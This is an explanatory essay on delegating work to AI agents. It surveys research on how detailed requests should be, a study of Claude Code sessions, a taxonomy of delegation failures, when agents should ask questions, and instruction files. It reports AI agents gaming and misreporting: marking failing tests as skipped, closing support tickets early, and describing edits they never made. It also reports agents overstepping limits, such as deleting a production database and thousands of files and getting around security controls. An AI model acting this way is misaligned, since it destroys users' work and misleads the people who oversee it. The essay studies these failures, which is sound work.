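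The manager can compare the two totals in a minute, then read the list of exceptions. Matching totals don't prove that every invoice went to the right supplier, so the manager should still check a sample of merged records.

*Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) suggests testing a specification, a written description of what a program should do, by giving it separately to two engineers or two models and checking whether their programs behave the same. The manager could test the request in a similar way by having two agents process the same 50 suppliers. If the lists differ, the request is probably ambiguous. It may still be ambiguous if they match, because both agents can make the same wrong guess.

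*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) reports an experiment suggesting that the concrete cases matter more than the headings. Its 72 participants each did one of two small programming jobs with ChatGPT. One job was to suggest meeting times that "respect typical working hours", without saying when those hours begin or end. A third wrote whatever prompts they liked. Another third first filled in a simple template with the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest had a longer template that also covered what must always hold, what the program must never do, how to treat unusual cases and how to choose between equally good answers.

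The simple template reduced failures on hidden tests by only 8.7%, while the longer one reduced them by 47.2%. So a "Constraints" heading may do little unless something makes the writer think about what could go wrong. The longer template also improved people's judgment of the result. Participants without it overestimated their code's correctness by about 23 percentage points, while those with it were more cautious even though their code was better.

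The comparison somewhat favors the longer template, because the hidden tests covered the same kinds of requirements that the template asked about. The participants had studied how to write requirements, the tasks took less than an hour, and the model, GPT-4o, is old. A newer model might fill more of the gaps, but it would still have to guess when this particular office opens.

### When writing the request becomes the work

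In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?*, Smékal (2026) wrote twelve descriptions of each of five software faults and ran an agent 2,700 times to test how the amount of detail affects the cost of running it. Cutting a full specification down to a short account of what the user needs raised the cost by 29.7%, with no measurable change in how often the agent fixed the fault. The success rate had little room to change, since the agent solved four of the five tasks at least 98% of the time.

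Runs were by far the cheapest when the description told the agent what the fix was, costing between 5% and 19% as much as runs with the full specification. But somebody had to find the fix first, and that was most of the job. *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (2026), a post on the blog Haskell for all, argues more generally that a specification that settles every choice in a program is as much work to write as the program. In terms of Amdahl's law, a person who finds the fix or writes such a specification takes back part of the work that the agent was supposed to speed up.

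Long instructions can also make the result worse. Yang and colleagues found that models' performance fell by up to 19% as the number of requirements in a prompt grew, though those models date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones follow long instructions better. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) examines 47 programming problems, selected as exceptions, on which less precise wording consistently produced better code. By contrast, in *The Specification Gap* (2026), the share of tests that agents' code passed fell steadily as the researchers removed detail from the specifications.

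*Good Benchmarks* (2026), which advises people who write test tasks for agents, recommends describing the end result and leaving the steps to the agent. A manager who dictates 30 spreadsheet operations has to work out all 30, and the agent may follow them even when a better way exists. But the request should include any steps that are required however good the result, such as having two people approve a payment when the law demands it.

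The best amount of detail probably lies in between. O'Reilly Radar's *Why AI Coding Agents Still Need Clear Specs* describes total cost as a U-shaped curve that is lowest around well-structured acceptance criteria. The article argues for this curve without measuring it, but Smékal's results fit it. Smékal removed one section of the specification at a time, and only removing the concrete acceptance cases reliably made the agent take more steps, 7% more on average. Removing the general success criteria, which described the same behavior in the abstract, made no measurable difference. Adding a few worked cases is therefore a good use of ten minutes for someone trying to improve a request.

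### Who decides what in Claude Code sessions

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) examines which decisions people make when they direct an agent and which they leave to it. It covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier, a model with instructions for labeling transcripts, listed the meaningful decisions in each session, labeled each as planning or execution, and attributed it to the person or to Claude. Planning decisions were about what to do, which approach to take and what counts as done. Execution decisions included which files to change, what code to write and which commands to run.

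On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. A typical session had about four turns, and Claude took around ten actions per prompt. Claude took about eight actions per turn when people made over 80% of the execution decisions, and about 16 when it made over 80% of the planning decisions.

A model also rated each person's expertise in the task at hand, from novice to expert. It considered how precisely they gave directions, what they asked Claude to verify, and whether they usually corrected Claude or Claude corrected them. An accountant who has never used Python still counts as an expert if they can tell Claude exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce and notice the month-end case it gets wrong.

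A typical novice prompt led to about five actions and 600 words of output, while a typical expert prompt led to 12 actions and 3,200 words. Expert prompts therefore meant fewer interruptions for the same amount of activity. But longer output also takes more checking, and word counts don't measure how much of it was useful.

Success rose with expertise as well. A session counted as a verified success if a model judged that the person had achieved their aim and found hard evidence of this, such as passing tests or saved code. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and people rated intermediate or higher did so in 28% to 33%. Most of the gain came between novice and intermediate, so a working knowledge of the subject seems to be enough for most purposes. Having a software job made less difference. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success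 34% of the time, compared with 29% for everyone else.

Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work, estimated value, month, subject and broad occupation group, which makes it less likely that experts just chose easier tasks. The bigger problem is that models rated both expertise and success from the same transcripts. A person whose session goes smoothly has fewer occasions to be corrected, and so may look more expert. Someone who asks for tests gets a higher expertise rating and is also more likely to leave the evidence required for verified success. This can't easily explain the whole difference, because the rate of at least partial success, which doesn't require hard evidence, also rose from 77% for novices to 91–92% for people at intermediate level and above.

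Nobody observed what happened after the sessions ended, so the company may have thrown away the code from a verified success a week later. The other 85% of novice sessions did not all fail, since many left no hard evidence. Onagh and Nayebi's experiment is better evidence that precise requests cause better results, because they assigned people to the templates at random.

### Finishing the task in the wrong way

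An agent can do what a person asked in a way the person would never have accepted. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) calls this a delegation failure, which occurs when an agent departs from the user's expectations about how it should carry out the task. The definition covers both instructions the agent broke and expectations the user never stated, but excludes cases in which the agent just wasn't good enough to solve the problem.

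The researchers collected 163,487 posts about AI agents from eight communities on the discussion site Reddit, written between January 2025 and June 2026. With the help of a model, they found 6,623 reports of such failures and sorted them into 23 categories in seven groups. They call the result MANDATE. The table gives each group's share of the reports, with an example from a user's account:

| Group | Share | Example |
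|---|---|---|
| Termination and resource failure | 29.0% | The agent called a model separately for each of 50 items, when a simple lookup would have worked |
| Adherence failure | 26.8% | The user approved a plan, and the agent quietly did something else |
| Misrepresentation | 17.3% | The agent reported a change to a file that it had never made |
| Autonomy boundary failure | 15.7% | The user wanted recommendations, and the agent started rewriting the text |
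| Social norm violation | 6.8% | The agent gave wrong answers with great confidence |
| Exposure of information | 2.5% | The agent revealed customers' names and reservation times |
| Deceptive optimization | 1.9% | Asked to make failing tests pass, the agent marked them to be skipped |

In most termination and resource failures, the agent kept running without making progress, but in some it stopped too early. A time or spending limit in the request would help with some of these failures. Autonomy boundary failures include taking on extra work, making drastic changes without asking, and asking for unnecessary permission. Many of them occur because the user assumed a constraint without stating it.

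As the skipped tests show, an agent can satisfy an easily checked acceptance criterion such as "all tests pass" without fixing anything. Another user judged a customer support agent by how quickly it resolved requests, and the agent began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were gone. An acceptance criterion therefore needs to be stated together with the goal, and sometimes with a constraint that rules out the obvious shortcut.

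Better requests can't prevent all of these failures. In the largest adherence category, which makes up 13% of all reports, agents ignored explicit instructions. Misrepresentation is also hard to prevent with a clearer goal, since few users would think to ask for a truthful report. Adherence failures fell from 31% to 21% of reports over the 18 months, which fits with models getting better at following instructions, but this share would also fall if people complained more about other things.

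Reddit users mostly post when something annoys or surprises them, so the percentages don't show how common each failure is. To estimate that better, Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users, each of whom read scenarios for five of the 23 categories. How often participants had experienced a failure was unrelated to how often it appeared on Reddit. Excessive flattery or apology, for example, made up 1.3% of the Reddit reports, but 13 of the 16 people who rated it had experienced it.

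Participants expected the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice. These included security circumvention, in which an agent gets around a safety control. Participants were judging written scenarios, so their ratings don't show what people actually catch, and only 14 to 17 people rated each category. Their expectation is still plausible, because flattery appears in the reply itself, while a disabled security check may appear only in a log. If they are right, people's own experience is a poor guide to what their requests should rule out, because it doesn't include the failures they missed.

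Participants most often proposed changing the agent's instructions, which made up 36% of their longer-term measures. One participant now tells the agent not to write code until they have agreed on the scope, and sets limits on time and repeated attempts. Such rules can go into a standing instruction file so users don't have to rewrite them for every task.

### Whether choosing goals will stay human

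Anthropic's finding that people made about 70% of planning decisions is weaker evidence than it seems for the common claim that people will go on choosing the goals while agents do the work. The study left out sessions that ran without a person, and every session it included contained at least one request from somebody. People were bound to make many of the planning decisions in such a sample, yet Claude still made about 30% of them.

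The claim also depends on what counts as a goal. The operations manager's goal of one record per supplier is only one possible method for the finance director, who wants to stop paying invoices twice. An agent given the director's goal might choose that method without the manager. As agents take on larger tasks, they will make more decisions that somebody now regards as setting goals. People can keep setting the most general goals while agents take over many of the smaller ones, which take up most of a manager's day.

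Models can already infer some of what people leave out. Yang and colleagues found that models reliably met 41.1% of the requirements missing from a prompt. The rate was 70.7% for format requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only in certain situations. In Sirdeshmukh and Wetter's *Implicit Intelligence* (2026), the best of 16 models passed 48.3% of 205 scenarios in which a simple request left out requirements that the agent could discover by looking around. Newer models probably do better on both measures.

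An agent can't discover some of the missing information on its own. Whether a company would rather pay a supplier late than risk paying twice depends on its cash, its relationship with that supplier, and perhaps an informal promise. A better model can ask about this, but it can't work it out from the supplier list. Even an agent that correctly predicted the manager's choice would need authority from the company to make that choice. So the claim is more convincing about who is responsible for a goal than about who thinks of it.

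Anthropic suggests that if expertise comes to matter less for success, models are probably starting to supply the judgment that users now bring. The gap in success between software workers and everyone else stayed about the same over the seven months, but that compares occupations, and an accountant can be the expert in an accounting task. The gap between novices and people with a working knowledge of their subject is more useful to follow.

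People sometimes work out their goal only after the work has begun. The researchers in Wen and colleagues' study often realized what they wanted to ask only after reading an answer to something else. An agent that produces a quick first draft can therefore help a person choose the goal, if the person has time to read it and change their mind.

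## When an agent should ask a question and when it should assume

When a request leaves something out, an agent can ask the person about it, state an assumption and carry on, or carry on without noticing the gap. Questions take up the person's time, while wrong guesses produce work that the person has to reject or, worse, accepts by mistake. A short calculation shows whether asking or assuming is better, but an agent can make it only for the gaps it has noticed.

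### How often agents notice a gap

Wen and colleagues also recorded how three deep research agents responded to questions with missing details. A model sorted 1,922 responses by whether the agent asked, stated an assumption or showed no sign of noticing, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on the 192 responses they had sorted by hand. When only the scope was missing, such as the period or the population, the agents asked about it in fewer than 2% of runs. When scope, technical terms and preferences were all missing, GPT-5.4 asked in 13% to 18% of runs, depending on the set of questions, and the two smaller agents asked in at most 2%. Most responses showed no sign that the agent had noticed the missing details.

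One of the questions was about inhaling tranexamic acid, a drug that reduces bleeding, after a tonsil operation. When the question didn't mention tonsils, an agent wrote mainly about bleeding from the lungs, and its score against the original question fell from 0.83 to 0.42. But some missing details are harmless. When the researchers removed the words "moderate-to-severe" from a question about an eczema drug, the agent's report still got full marks, so asking about severity would have wasted the person's time.

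In three of the four conditions, scores fell further for agents that stated an assumption than for agents that missed the gap. This is probably because agents notice large gaps and overlook small ones, so the agents that stated assumptions had harder questions. For example, when "a fungus" replaced the name of a species, an agent explained which two kinds of organism it would cover, and its score still fell from 0.75 to 0.25.

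Nobody read the agents' assumptions in this experiment, so the comparison also leaves out the main benefit of stating one, which is that a person can quickly spot a wrong guess. If a report begins "I included only active suppliers", the operations manager can correct it in one line. Without that sentence, the manager may use the report as it is. Nobody could answer the agents' questions in the experiment either, and developers mostly test such agents on questions that need no clarification, so agents may ask more often in an ordinary conversation.

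### The rule and a worked example

An agent should ask when the chance of a wrong guess, multiplied by its cost, exceeds the cost of asking:

ask if *p* × *C* > *q*

Here *p* is the chance that the guess is wrong, *C* is what a wrong guess costs, and *q* is what the question costs.

Suppose a human assistant is preparing a supplier report for a manager and doesn't know whether to group the suppliers by country or by product. Asking takes 5 minutes, and a wrong guess takes an hour to fix. If the guess has a 20% chance of being wrong, guessing leads to 12 minutes of rework on average, so the assistant should ask. If the chance is 5%, the average falls to 3 minutes, so the assistant should guess. Asking and guessing take the same time on average when the chance is 5/60, or about 8%.

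This version of the rule assumes that the answer always prevents the mistake, but the manager may not know the answer, or the assistant may misunderstand it. If answers prevent only half the mistakes, asking saves only half as much.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, train agents with a fuller version of the rule:

value of a question = expected result after asking − expected result without asking

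The idea goes back to Ronald Howard's 1966 information value theory, which assumes an ideal decision maker. CLEAT instead measures what a particular agent does with the answer. In one test, a traveler answered by asking for "the same airline logo on every plane". The untrained model copied this phrase into a malformed search, so the answer did not help. The trained model used the hint to choose a suitable itinerary.

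The answer to a question can also reveal a lot about a person without helping the agent decide. If an agent has to choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times, it helps to ask when the traveler has to be there, but not which airline they prefer.

Huang and colleagues estimated the value of a question by running an agent several times from the same point in a task, with and without the question, and comparing the results. They trained a small additional model to predict the difference, and the agent asks if the prediction is above zero. On IN3, which mixes vague and complete instructions, an agent using the small model Qwen3-4B asked a question in response to 85.6% of the vague ones. It was right about whether to ask for 83.95% of all instructions, compared with 65.74% for the same model without training and 77.47% for the best alternative, which was trained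 on example conversations.

CLEAT was less accurate across all instructions than on the vague ones alone, so it must have done worse on the complete ones, asking a needless question about more than 16% of them. It asked about most of the vague instructions but recovered only about two thirds of the missing details, weighted by importance.

In another comparison, Huang and colleagues trained the agent to favour questions that would reveal the most about the user over those that would most improve the result. The agent then completed 23% of a set of airline customer-service tasks instead of 35%. It also did worse in the other five tests, but by smaller margins.

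CLEAT doesn't penalize questions unless a test sets a penalty, although each question may use up one of a limited number of turns. An agent trained this way could take five minutes of a manager's time to save one minute. With a real person, the agent should ask only if the predicted benefit outweighs the demand on that person's attention.

### Which questions are worth asking

In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied which kinds of missing information do the most harm. They had a model remove one to three kinds of information from real bug reports for open-source software, and gave 700 of the resulting reports to a coding agent. The agent fixed 23.7% of the bugs, compared with 43.8% when it had the full reports.

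The researchers used Shapley values, a method from game theory, to measure how much each kind of information in the report contributed to whether the agent fixed the bug. Each value is the average difference a kind of information makes when it is added to the others, over all the orders in which they could be added. Information about the error, such as the exact message on the screen, had the highest value, at 0.183. Suggestions about how to make the fix came next at 0.098, and a description of the correct behavior scored 0.057.

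The margins of error overlap, so this order is only a rough guide. The paper also argues that reports tend to leave out the less useful information, but its text and table give opposite figures for how often error information and correct behavior are missing. That argument is hard to rely on until somebody corrects the text or the table.

Even a question about important information is useless if the person can't answer it. The researchers compared questions that could be answered from the full bug report with those that couldn't. The answerable ones were more often about something the user could see or do, such as checking the Python version or copying the error output. The others were more often about the program's inner workings, such as the order in which its hidden components run. Similarly, the operations manager can send a screenshot of a rejected invoice but probably can't say which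 database rule rejected it.

Vijayvargiya and colleagues then trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask for useful information that the user is likely to have. They tested it on 250 vague bug reports, with a separate agent making the repairs. The agent fixed 36.8% of the bugs with CLARITI's questions and 35.6% with GPT-5's, a difference of only three bugs. CLARITI asked fewer questions, averaging 3.0 per report compared with 5.1 for GPT-5.

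Training without answerability lowered the success rate to 24.4%, hardly better than the 22.4% the agent reached without asking questions. Even with the full training, only 37% of CLARITI's questions were answerable. If an assistant's questions get useful answers only that often, asking a question to avoid a 20% chance of an hour's rework saves about 4.5 minutes on average, less than the 5 minutes the question takes.

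### How much agents find out by asking

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested more recent models on larger jobs. It adapted 100 programming jobs from the freelance marketplace Upwork, for which clients had paid at least $4,000 each. The agent received an incomplete request and could question a model that played the client and knew the full requirements. The agent then wrote the software without further help. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, wrote software that passed every acceptance test in 67% of the jobs.

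Li and colleagues also tested two cheaper models, both without any questions and with the full requirements from the start. The table shows these results beside those for the bug reports. The last column gives the share of the loss from missing information that questions recovered.

| Test | No questions | With questions | Full information | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug reports, questions from GPT-5 | 22.4% | 35.6% | 41.6% | 69% |
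| Bug reports, questions from CLARITI | 22.4% | 36.8% | 41.6% | 75% |
| Upwork jobs, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% | 62% |
| Upwork jobs, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% | 52% |

Questions made an especially large difference on the Upwork jobs, because a client's first message rarely contains enough detail to build a whole program. But the agents stopped asking too early. In a typical conversation, they obtained full information about only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements, depending on the model. They could ask as many questions as they liked without penalty, so limited client time can't explain why they stopped. They probably didn't notice what else was missing, or expected to work it out from the files.

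Even when the client had fully explained a requirement, the agents later described it wrongly in 3% to 6% of cases. So a person who has answered an agent's question still has a reason to check that part of the result.

### How fast agents change the calculation

In the example of the supplier report, most of the time lost to a wrong guess was the assistant's hour of rework. An agent may need only a few minutes to redo the report, but the manager still has to look at the wrong draft and say what should change, which might take 2 minutes. A 5-minute question would take longer than the correction it could prevent, so the agent should guess, no matter how likely it is to be wrong.

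The computing is cheap as well. Li and colleagues report that their jobs cost an average of $0.10 with GPT-5.6 Luna, $5.39 with GPT-6 Astra and $11.03 with Claude Fable 5.1. Even a complete second attempt with the most expensive of these models costs the same as 11 minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour.

When a request has two plausible readings, an agent can produce a draft for each and let the manager choose. Comparing two one-page reports may take a minute, and the manager doesn't have to imagine either of them. This is especially useful for people who don't know what they want until they see it. The method becomes impractical when there are many choices, since three independent choices between two options require eight drafts. It also works badly for long documents, because someone has to read every draft.

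Sometimes an agent can avoid the question by leaving the choice open in the result. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a user asks for a script that calculates an average from a table but doesn't say which column to use. The untrained model's script always used the first column, while the trained model's script let the user name the column, so the model didn't need to ask.

Being able to redo work quickly helps only if the manager notices the mistake. A report with the wrong grouping is easy to spot, but one that uses last year's exchange rates may look normal. If the company relies on that report, a faster agent does nothing to reduce the resulting harm.

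Questions also take more of a manager's time when that person oversees several agents. A manager with one agent may have little else to do while it waits, but a manager with eight has to stop checking another agent's work to answer, and then find their place in it again. If switching takes 2 minutes, the 5-minute question takes 7 minutes in total.

Even a busy manager's agents should sometimes ask, because correcting a wrong draft interrupts the manager too. With that interruption included, the 2-minute correction now takes 4 minutes. Having more agents favors guessing mainly when they can repair most of the damage themselves. If the manager would need an hour to fix a wrong guess, a 7-minute question is worth asking whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 12%.

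An agent can save some of this time by asking its questions together. Five 1-minute questions take 15 minutes if each requires a separate 2-minute switch, but 7 if they arrive at once. Asking early may also improve the work. GPT-5.6 Luna succeeded in 49% of the Upwork jobs when it had to finish asking before it started coding, but in 26% when it could also ask while coding. For GLM-5.3 Flash, the figures were 39% and 13%.

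This result is surprising because an agent that can ask at any time could also ask everything at the start. Li and colleagues suggest that answers that arrived mid-task led the agents to confuse their old assumptions with the current requirements. The researchers compared the two methods only on these cheaper models, and stronger ones may handle such answers better.

A good time for an agent to ask questions is after it has inspected the files but before it has changed anything. The agents in this experiment could inspect the files first, which is important for any agent that asks its questions all at once. The operations manager's agent, which merged customer records, couldn't have asked about the 212 pairs with the same name but different tax numbers until it had read the records.

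### When a mistake can't be undone

Suppose an agent is about to delete a database, and a small company would lose 500 hours of work if it were the wrong one. A 5-minute question is worth asking if the chance of a mistake is greater than one in 6,000. Even an agent that is 99.9% sure should ask, because a 0.1% chance of a mistake means an expected loss of half an hour. Agents and people probably can't tell a risk of one in 1,000 from one in 10,000 in the middle of a task. For actions like this, it is safer to require a question every time than to rely on the agent's estimate.

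An agent that acts without asking can cause serious damage. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on April 24, 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database during a routine task in a test system. The deletion took nine seconds and a single request to the company's cloud provider, Railway. In an account reproduced in the AI Incident Database, the founder, Jer Crane, writes that the agent chose the deletion as a fix "entirely on its own initiative".

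Crane could have answered a question about this in a minute. But under the rule, the agent would have asked only if it had estimated the stakes correctly. An agent that mistakes a production volume for part of a test system will expect almost no harm from deleting it, so it won't ask. The published accounts don't show whether that happened here. When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it replied that it had violated every principle it was given. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

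The mistake did less damage than it first appeared to. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the company had recovered the database and that the customer was running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware adds that such deletion requests used to take effect immediately, with no way to undo them, and that Railway has since extended its 48-hour delay on deletions to cover them.

A delay can greatly reduce the harm from a wrong guess, though it doesn't make one less likely. If restoring the database takes an hour, the break-even chance of a mistake rises from one in 6,000 to one in 12, the same as for the assistant's report. The person still has to notice the deletion within 48 hours, which is likely for a database that customers use every day and less likely for an archive.

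Other agents have deleted files during ordinary work. Fadilpašić (2026) reports in *'I broke something'* that a Claude Code agent deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reports that the agent also deleted a year of lecture notes. Such cases make the news because they are dramatic, so they don't indicate how often agents do this, but they show that a task's danger isn't always apparent from the request. Renumbering pages sounds harmless, and an agent that considered the risk only at the start would have had no reason to ask. An agent therefore has to consider the risk again before each action it can't undo.

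### What simulated users leave out

The experiments in which agents got answers all used a model in place of the user. Vijayvargiya and colleagues had already done this in 2025, when they tested coding agents with a simulated user that could see the full bug report. Simulating users makes experiments cheap and repeatable, but it leaves out real users' delays, fatigue and uncertainty about what they want.

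The success rates in these experiments don't account for how long an answer takes. A real manager may not answer until the next morning, which is too late if somebody needs the result that evening.

Real people also discover some of their requirements along the way. Li and colleagues examined the original conversations between clients and freelancers and found that, on average, 69% of the requirements missing from the first request came up in the first quarter of the conversation. This supports asking early, but nearly a third came up later. Some clients may not have thought of these any sooner, in which case asking at the start would not have uncovered them.

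The simulated client made mistakes even though it had the full requirements. A second model reviewed its 4,418 replies before they reached the agent and asked for changes to 561. About 300 of those replies were wrong. The review corrected most of these errors, but few real clients have anyone to check their replies. A client's wrong answer can be worse than an agent's wrong guess, because the agent has less reason to mention the answer as an assumption.

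A simulated user also answers the twentieth question as carefully as the first. A person may start replying "yes, fine" to everything, after which each further question yields less information and makes the next answer less reliable. For these reasons, the experiments probably overstate the benefit of asking. But they may understate it in one respect, because Li and colleagues' simulated client answered only what the agent asked. A real person often volunteers more, as the operations manager did after remembering that the billing system still used the old record numbers.

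None of the experiments had one person answering several agents at once, which is when the time taken by each question matters most. The 5 minutes in the worked example is therefore only an assumption. To measure how much questions slow people down, researchers would have to give people several agents to direct, vary how often the agents ask, and count how much usable work each person completes in a day.

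## Giving agents the context and access they lack

A new colleague in the operations manager's office would probably have learned within a month that the billing system still needed the old record numbers, by overhearing a complaint or making a mistake that somebody corrected. The agent that merged the customer records may write better database code than that colleague, but the model behind it normally doesn't change between sessions, so the agent loses what it learned in one session unless it or a person saves it somewhere.

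### Why an agent doesn't know something

Suppose an agent archives a supplier that the company still needs. The supplier has a foreign bank account, and the treasurer has to agree before anyone archives a supplier like that, but the agent didn't ask. If nobody ever wrote the rule down, somebody has to. If the rule is in an email thread that the agent can't open, the agent needs access. But if it is on page 14 of a manual that the agent loaded that morning and didn't follow, more writing and more access won't help, and a longer manual may make things worse.

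Knowledge that people use but don't write down is often called tacit knowledge, after the philosopher Michael Polanyi's 1966 remark that "we can know more than we can tell". *Hivemind* (2026), a proposal for sharing such knowledge within companies, counts as tacit the reasons behind design decisions, the memory of past failures, team conventions and rules of thumb. Some people hide what they know from colleagues, but more often they are too busy to explain it, or they work remotely and miss the casual conversations where it used to come up.

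Much of this knowledge is tacit only in a loose sense, since the manager could explain the treasurer's rule in one sentence if asked. Polanyi's remark more strictly fits an experienced buyer who can tell that a supplier is in trouble but can't say how. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) proposes having a model study an expert's decisions and describe the knowledge behind them. *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI* (2026) cites evidence that such descriptions help pass the knowledge on, but notes that the best form for them is still unknown. The method needs many recorded decisions, so it is better suited to capturing the judgment of a buyer with thousands of past orders than a rule that matters twice a year.

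People who work together also rely on common ground, the knowledge and assumptions that they share and know they share. If the manager tells an old colleague to "do the list like last time", both know which list and which time. *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004) argues that teamwork depends on people being able to predict each other's attitudes and actions. *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player" in Joint Human-Agent Activity* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004), from the same group, sets out what machines would need to take part. It points out that the agreement to work together is mostly tacit, and that partners signal subtly whether they are still keeping to it.

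Hochstein applies two of the ten challenges to today's agents. An agent should model what the people around it believe and do, and be able to work out their current state and intentions by observing them. Hochstein thinks current agents lack a good model of the engineer's goals and state, and so can't judge when to compete for the engineer's attention. Documents can't fully solve this, because a file can record that the treasurer must agree, but not that the treasurer is furious about last week's mistake and will want to see every record.

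### Connecting an agent to company systems

A connector is software that lets an agent search and read a company system, such as the sales database or the help desk, and sometimes change it. *Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues, 2026) tested how much an agent can learn this way. The researchers generated a fictional financial company with 250 customers, 2,500 deals, 3,000 support requests and 3,506 recorded calls, and gave agents permission to read it all. For 27 questions, the rules needed to answer were stated in the question itself or in a company document. The four strongest models answered 22 to 25 of these correctly when they could run code.

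The researchers then asked eight questions that depended on facts that neither the question nor any document stated, but that other data contained evidence of. One question was what discount a customer was owed for poor service. The contract record showed zero. But at the end of a recorded call, a salesperson had promised five percentage points for each month with an urgent support request, up to 15, and the customer had reached that maximum. The best agent, which used Claude Fable 5.1, got 18 of its 24 attempts right. Four of the six models got at most 6 right.

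Agents did worst when several records looked alike and only dates showed which one counted. One such question asked which renewal offer a customer had signed. Another asked who had the most open work on a project list that existed in an old and a current version. Twelve agents made 72 attempts at these two questions and succeeded once. The four strongest agents made fewer lookups on them than on any other question and never declined to answer, so they seem to have stopped searching once they found a plausible record.

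Being able to run code raised GPT-6 Astra's score from 8 to 24 on the 27 questions with stated rules, but it didn't help with the hidden facts, where the model got 12 of 24 attempts right with code and 13 without. Gruenbaum and colleagues suggest writing down the handful of facts that an employee learns in the first weeks, which is sensible, but they haven't tested it yet. They also didn't measure how well a person would do with the same systems, and their results come from a single invented company, in which the helpful remarks were added to the ends of unrelated calls.

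Retrieval has a similar weakness. The agent or its harness searches a collection of documents and loads only the matching passages, which saves space in the context window. But the agent needs some sign that there is something to search for, and an old procedure can match the search as well as the current one.

Software Mansion's *Going 10x*, a guide for programmers, warns that an agent on a new remote machine starts without the user's tools, passwords or local data. The guide recommends keeping the setup instructions with the code so that the agent can build and test the program itself.

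### Instruction files and written procedures

The most direct way to give an agent a fact is to put it in the prompt, but the person has to think of the fact and repeat it in every new session. Programmers therefore keep standing instructions in a file, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the harness loads at the start of each session. More than 60,000 public code repositories contain such a file.

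Files such as AGENTS.md, which give coding agents context about a project, are popular but have shown little effect on success rates. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had written such a file. Each agent worked without a file, with the developers' file, and with a model-generated one. Compared with having no file, the success rate was 2.4% higher on average with the developers' files and 2% lower with the generated ones, but either difference could be due to chance. On 300 tasks from better-known projects, it was 0.5% lower with generated files. The generated files also increased the cost of a run by 20% to 23%.

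The agents did follow the instructions in the files. When a file mentioned a particular installation tool, they used it 1.6 times per task, and otherwise almost never. Many of the files also contained overviews of the project, but these didn't help the agents find the relevant code any sooner. The experiment may understate the value of the files, because a model had first rewritten each of the 138 tasks as a detailed description, which left less for a file to add. It also measured only whether the code passed its tests, so it didn't count the benefit of a file that made the code follow the team's conventions.

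*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (2026) found that with a file, the median time per task fell from 99 to 70 seconds and the median output was 17% shorter. To try to explain why the studies disagree, Khatri (2026), in *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, ran two agents on 17 tasks with no context, with the full file, and with a set of reference pages to consult when needed. Claude Code succeeded in 53% to 56% of runs and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in 53% to 59%, with no reliable difference between the conditions. The same task was often easy for one agent and hard for the other, so studies that use different agents may reach different conclusions.

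Khatri also examined the runs that had nearly succeeded and found that the agents had lacked skill rather than information. One had built a whole optimization step correctly except for a bug that no instruction file would have prevented. But the study had so few tasks that it would have missed even a 30-point effect almost half the time. It did find one practical benefit. In a project whose instruction file included a warning that the full set of tests takes over 20 minutes, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7 and finished in 34 minutes instead of 45, though that comparison is based on five tasks.

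Written procedures for a particular kind of task, which programmers call skills, have a much larger effect. The agent loads a skill when it is relevant to the task. *SkillsBench* (2026) compared the same models with and without carefully prepared skills on 87 tasks, and success rose by an average of 16.6 percentage points. The gain ranged from 4.1 to 25.7 points, depending on the model and harness, and short procedures worked better than exhaustive ones. Skills probably help more than a typical AGENTS.md because they contain steps the agent needs, while much of an AGENTS.md describes things the agent could have found in the code.

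Agents are not yet good at writing skills for themselves. In *Skill∞* (2026), an agent succeeded on 45.5% of attempts without skills, 56.4% with skills prepared by people and 42.9% with skills it had generated itself. *SoK* (2026), a survey of research on skills, reports a similar result from an earlier version of SkillsBench, where self-generated skills lowered success by 1.3 points. But *Skill∞* also proposes a method that improves a skill automatically, and this method reached 60.7%. So people may not have to write every procedure, at least where a test can show whether a procedure works.

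### When the instructions are out of date

Teams rarely update their instruction files. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a count of 441 company repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed since they were added. To test the effect of outdated files, they built 40 small projects in which the file prescribed one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might say to report progress with a command called print, although the team had since moved to a logging system.

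The agents followed the outdated file in 90.1% of their choices. Claude Code mentioned the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file. Codex mentioned it in only 2 of 80 runs, and in 20 runs it rewrote working code to match the file. The projects' original tests then failed in 17 of those 20 runs.

Xu and Wu attribute this to the harness presenting the file as an instruction, while the code arrives as the result of a tool call. Developers train models to give tool results less authority, so that a stranger can't take control of an agent by planting commands in a web page. Adding one sentence to the user's own instruction file, stating that existing code takes precedence over documentation, raised the share of choices that followed the code from 4.2% to 91.4%.

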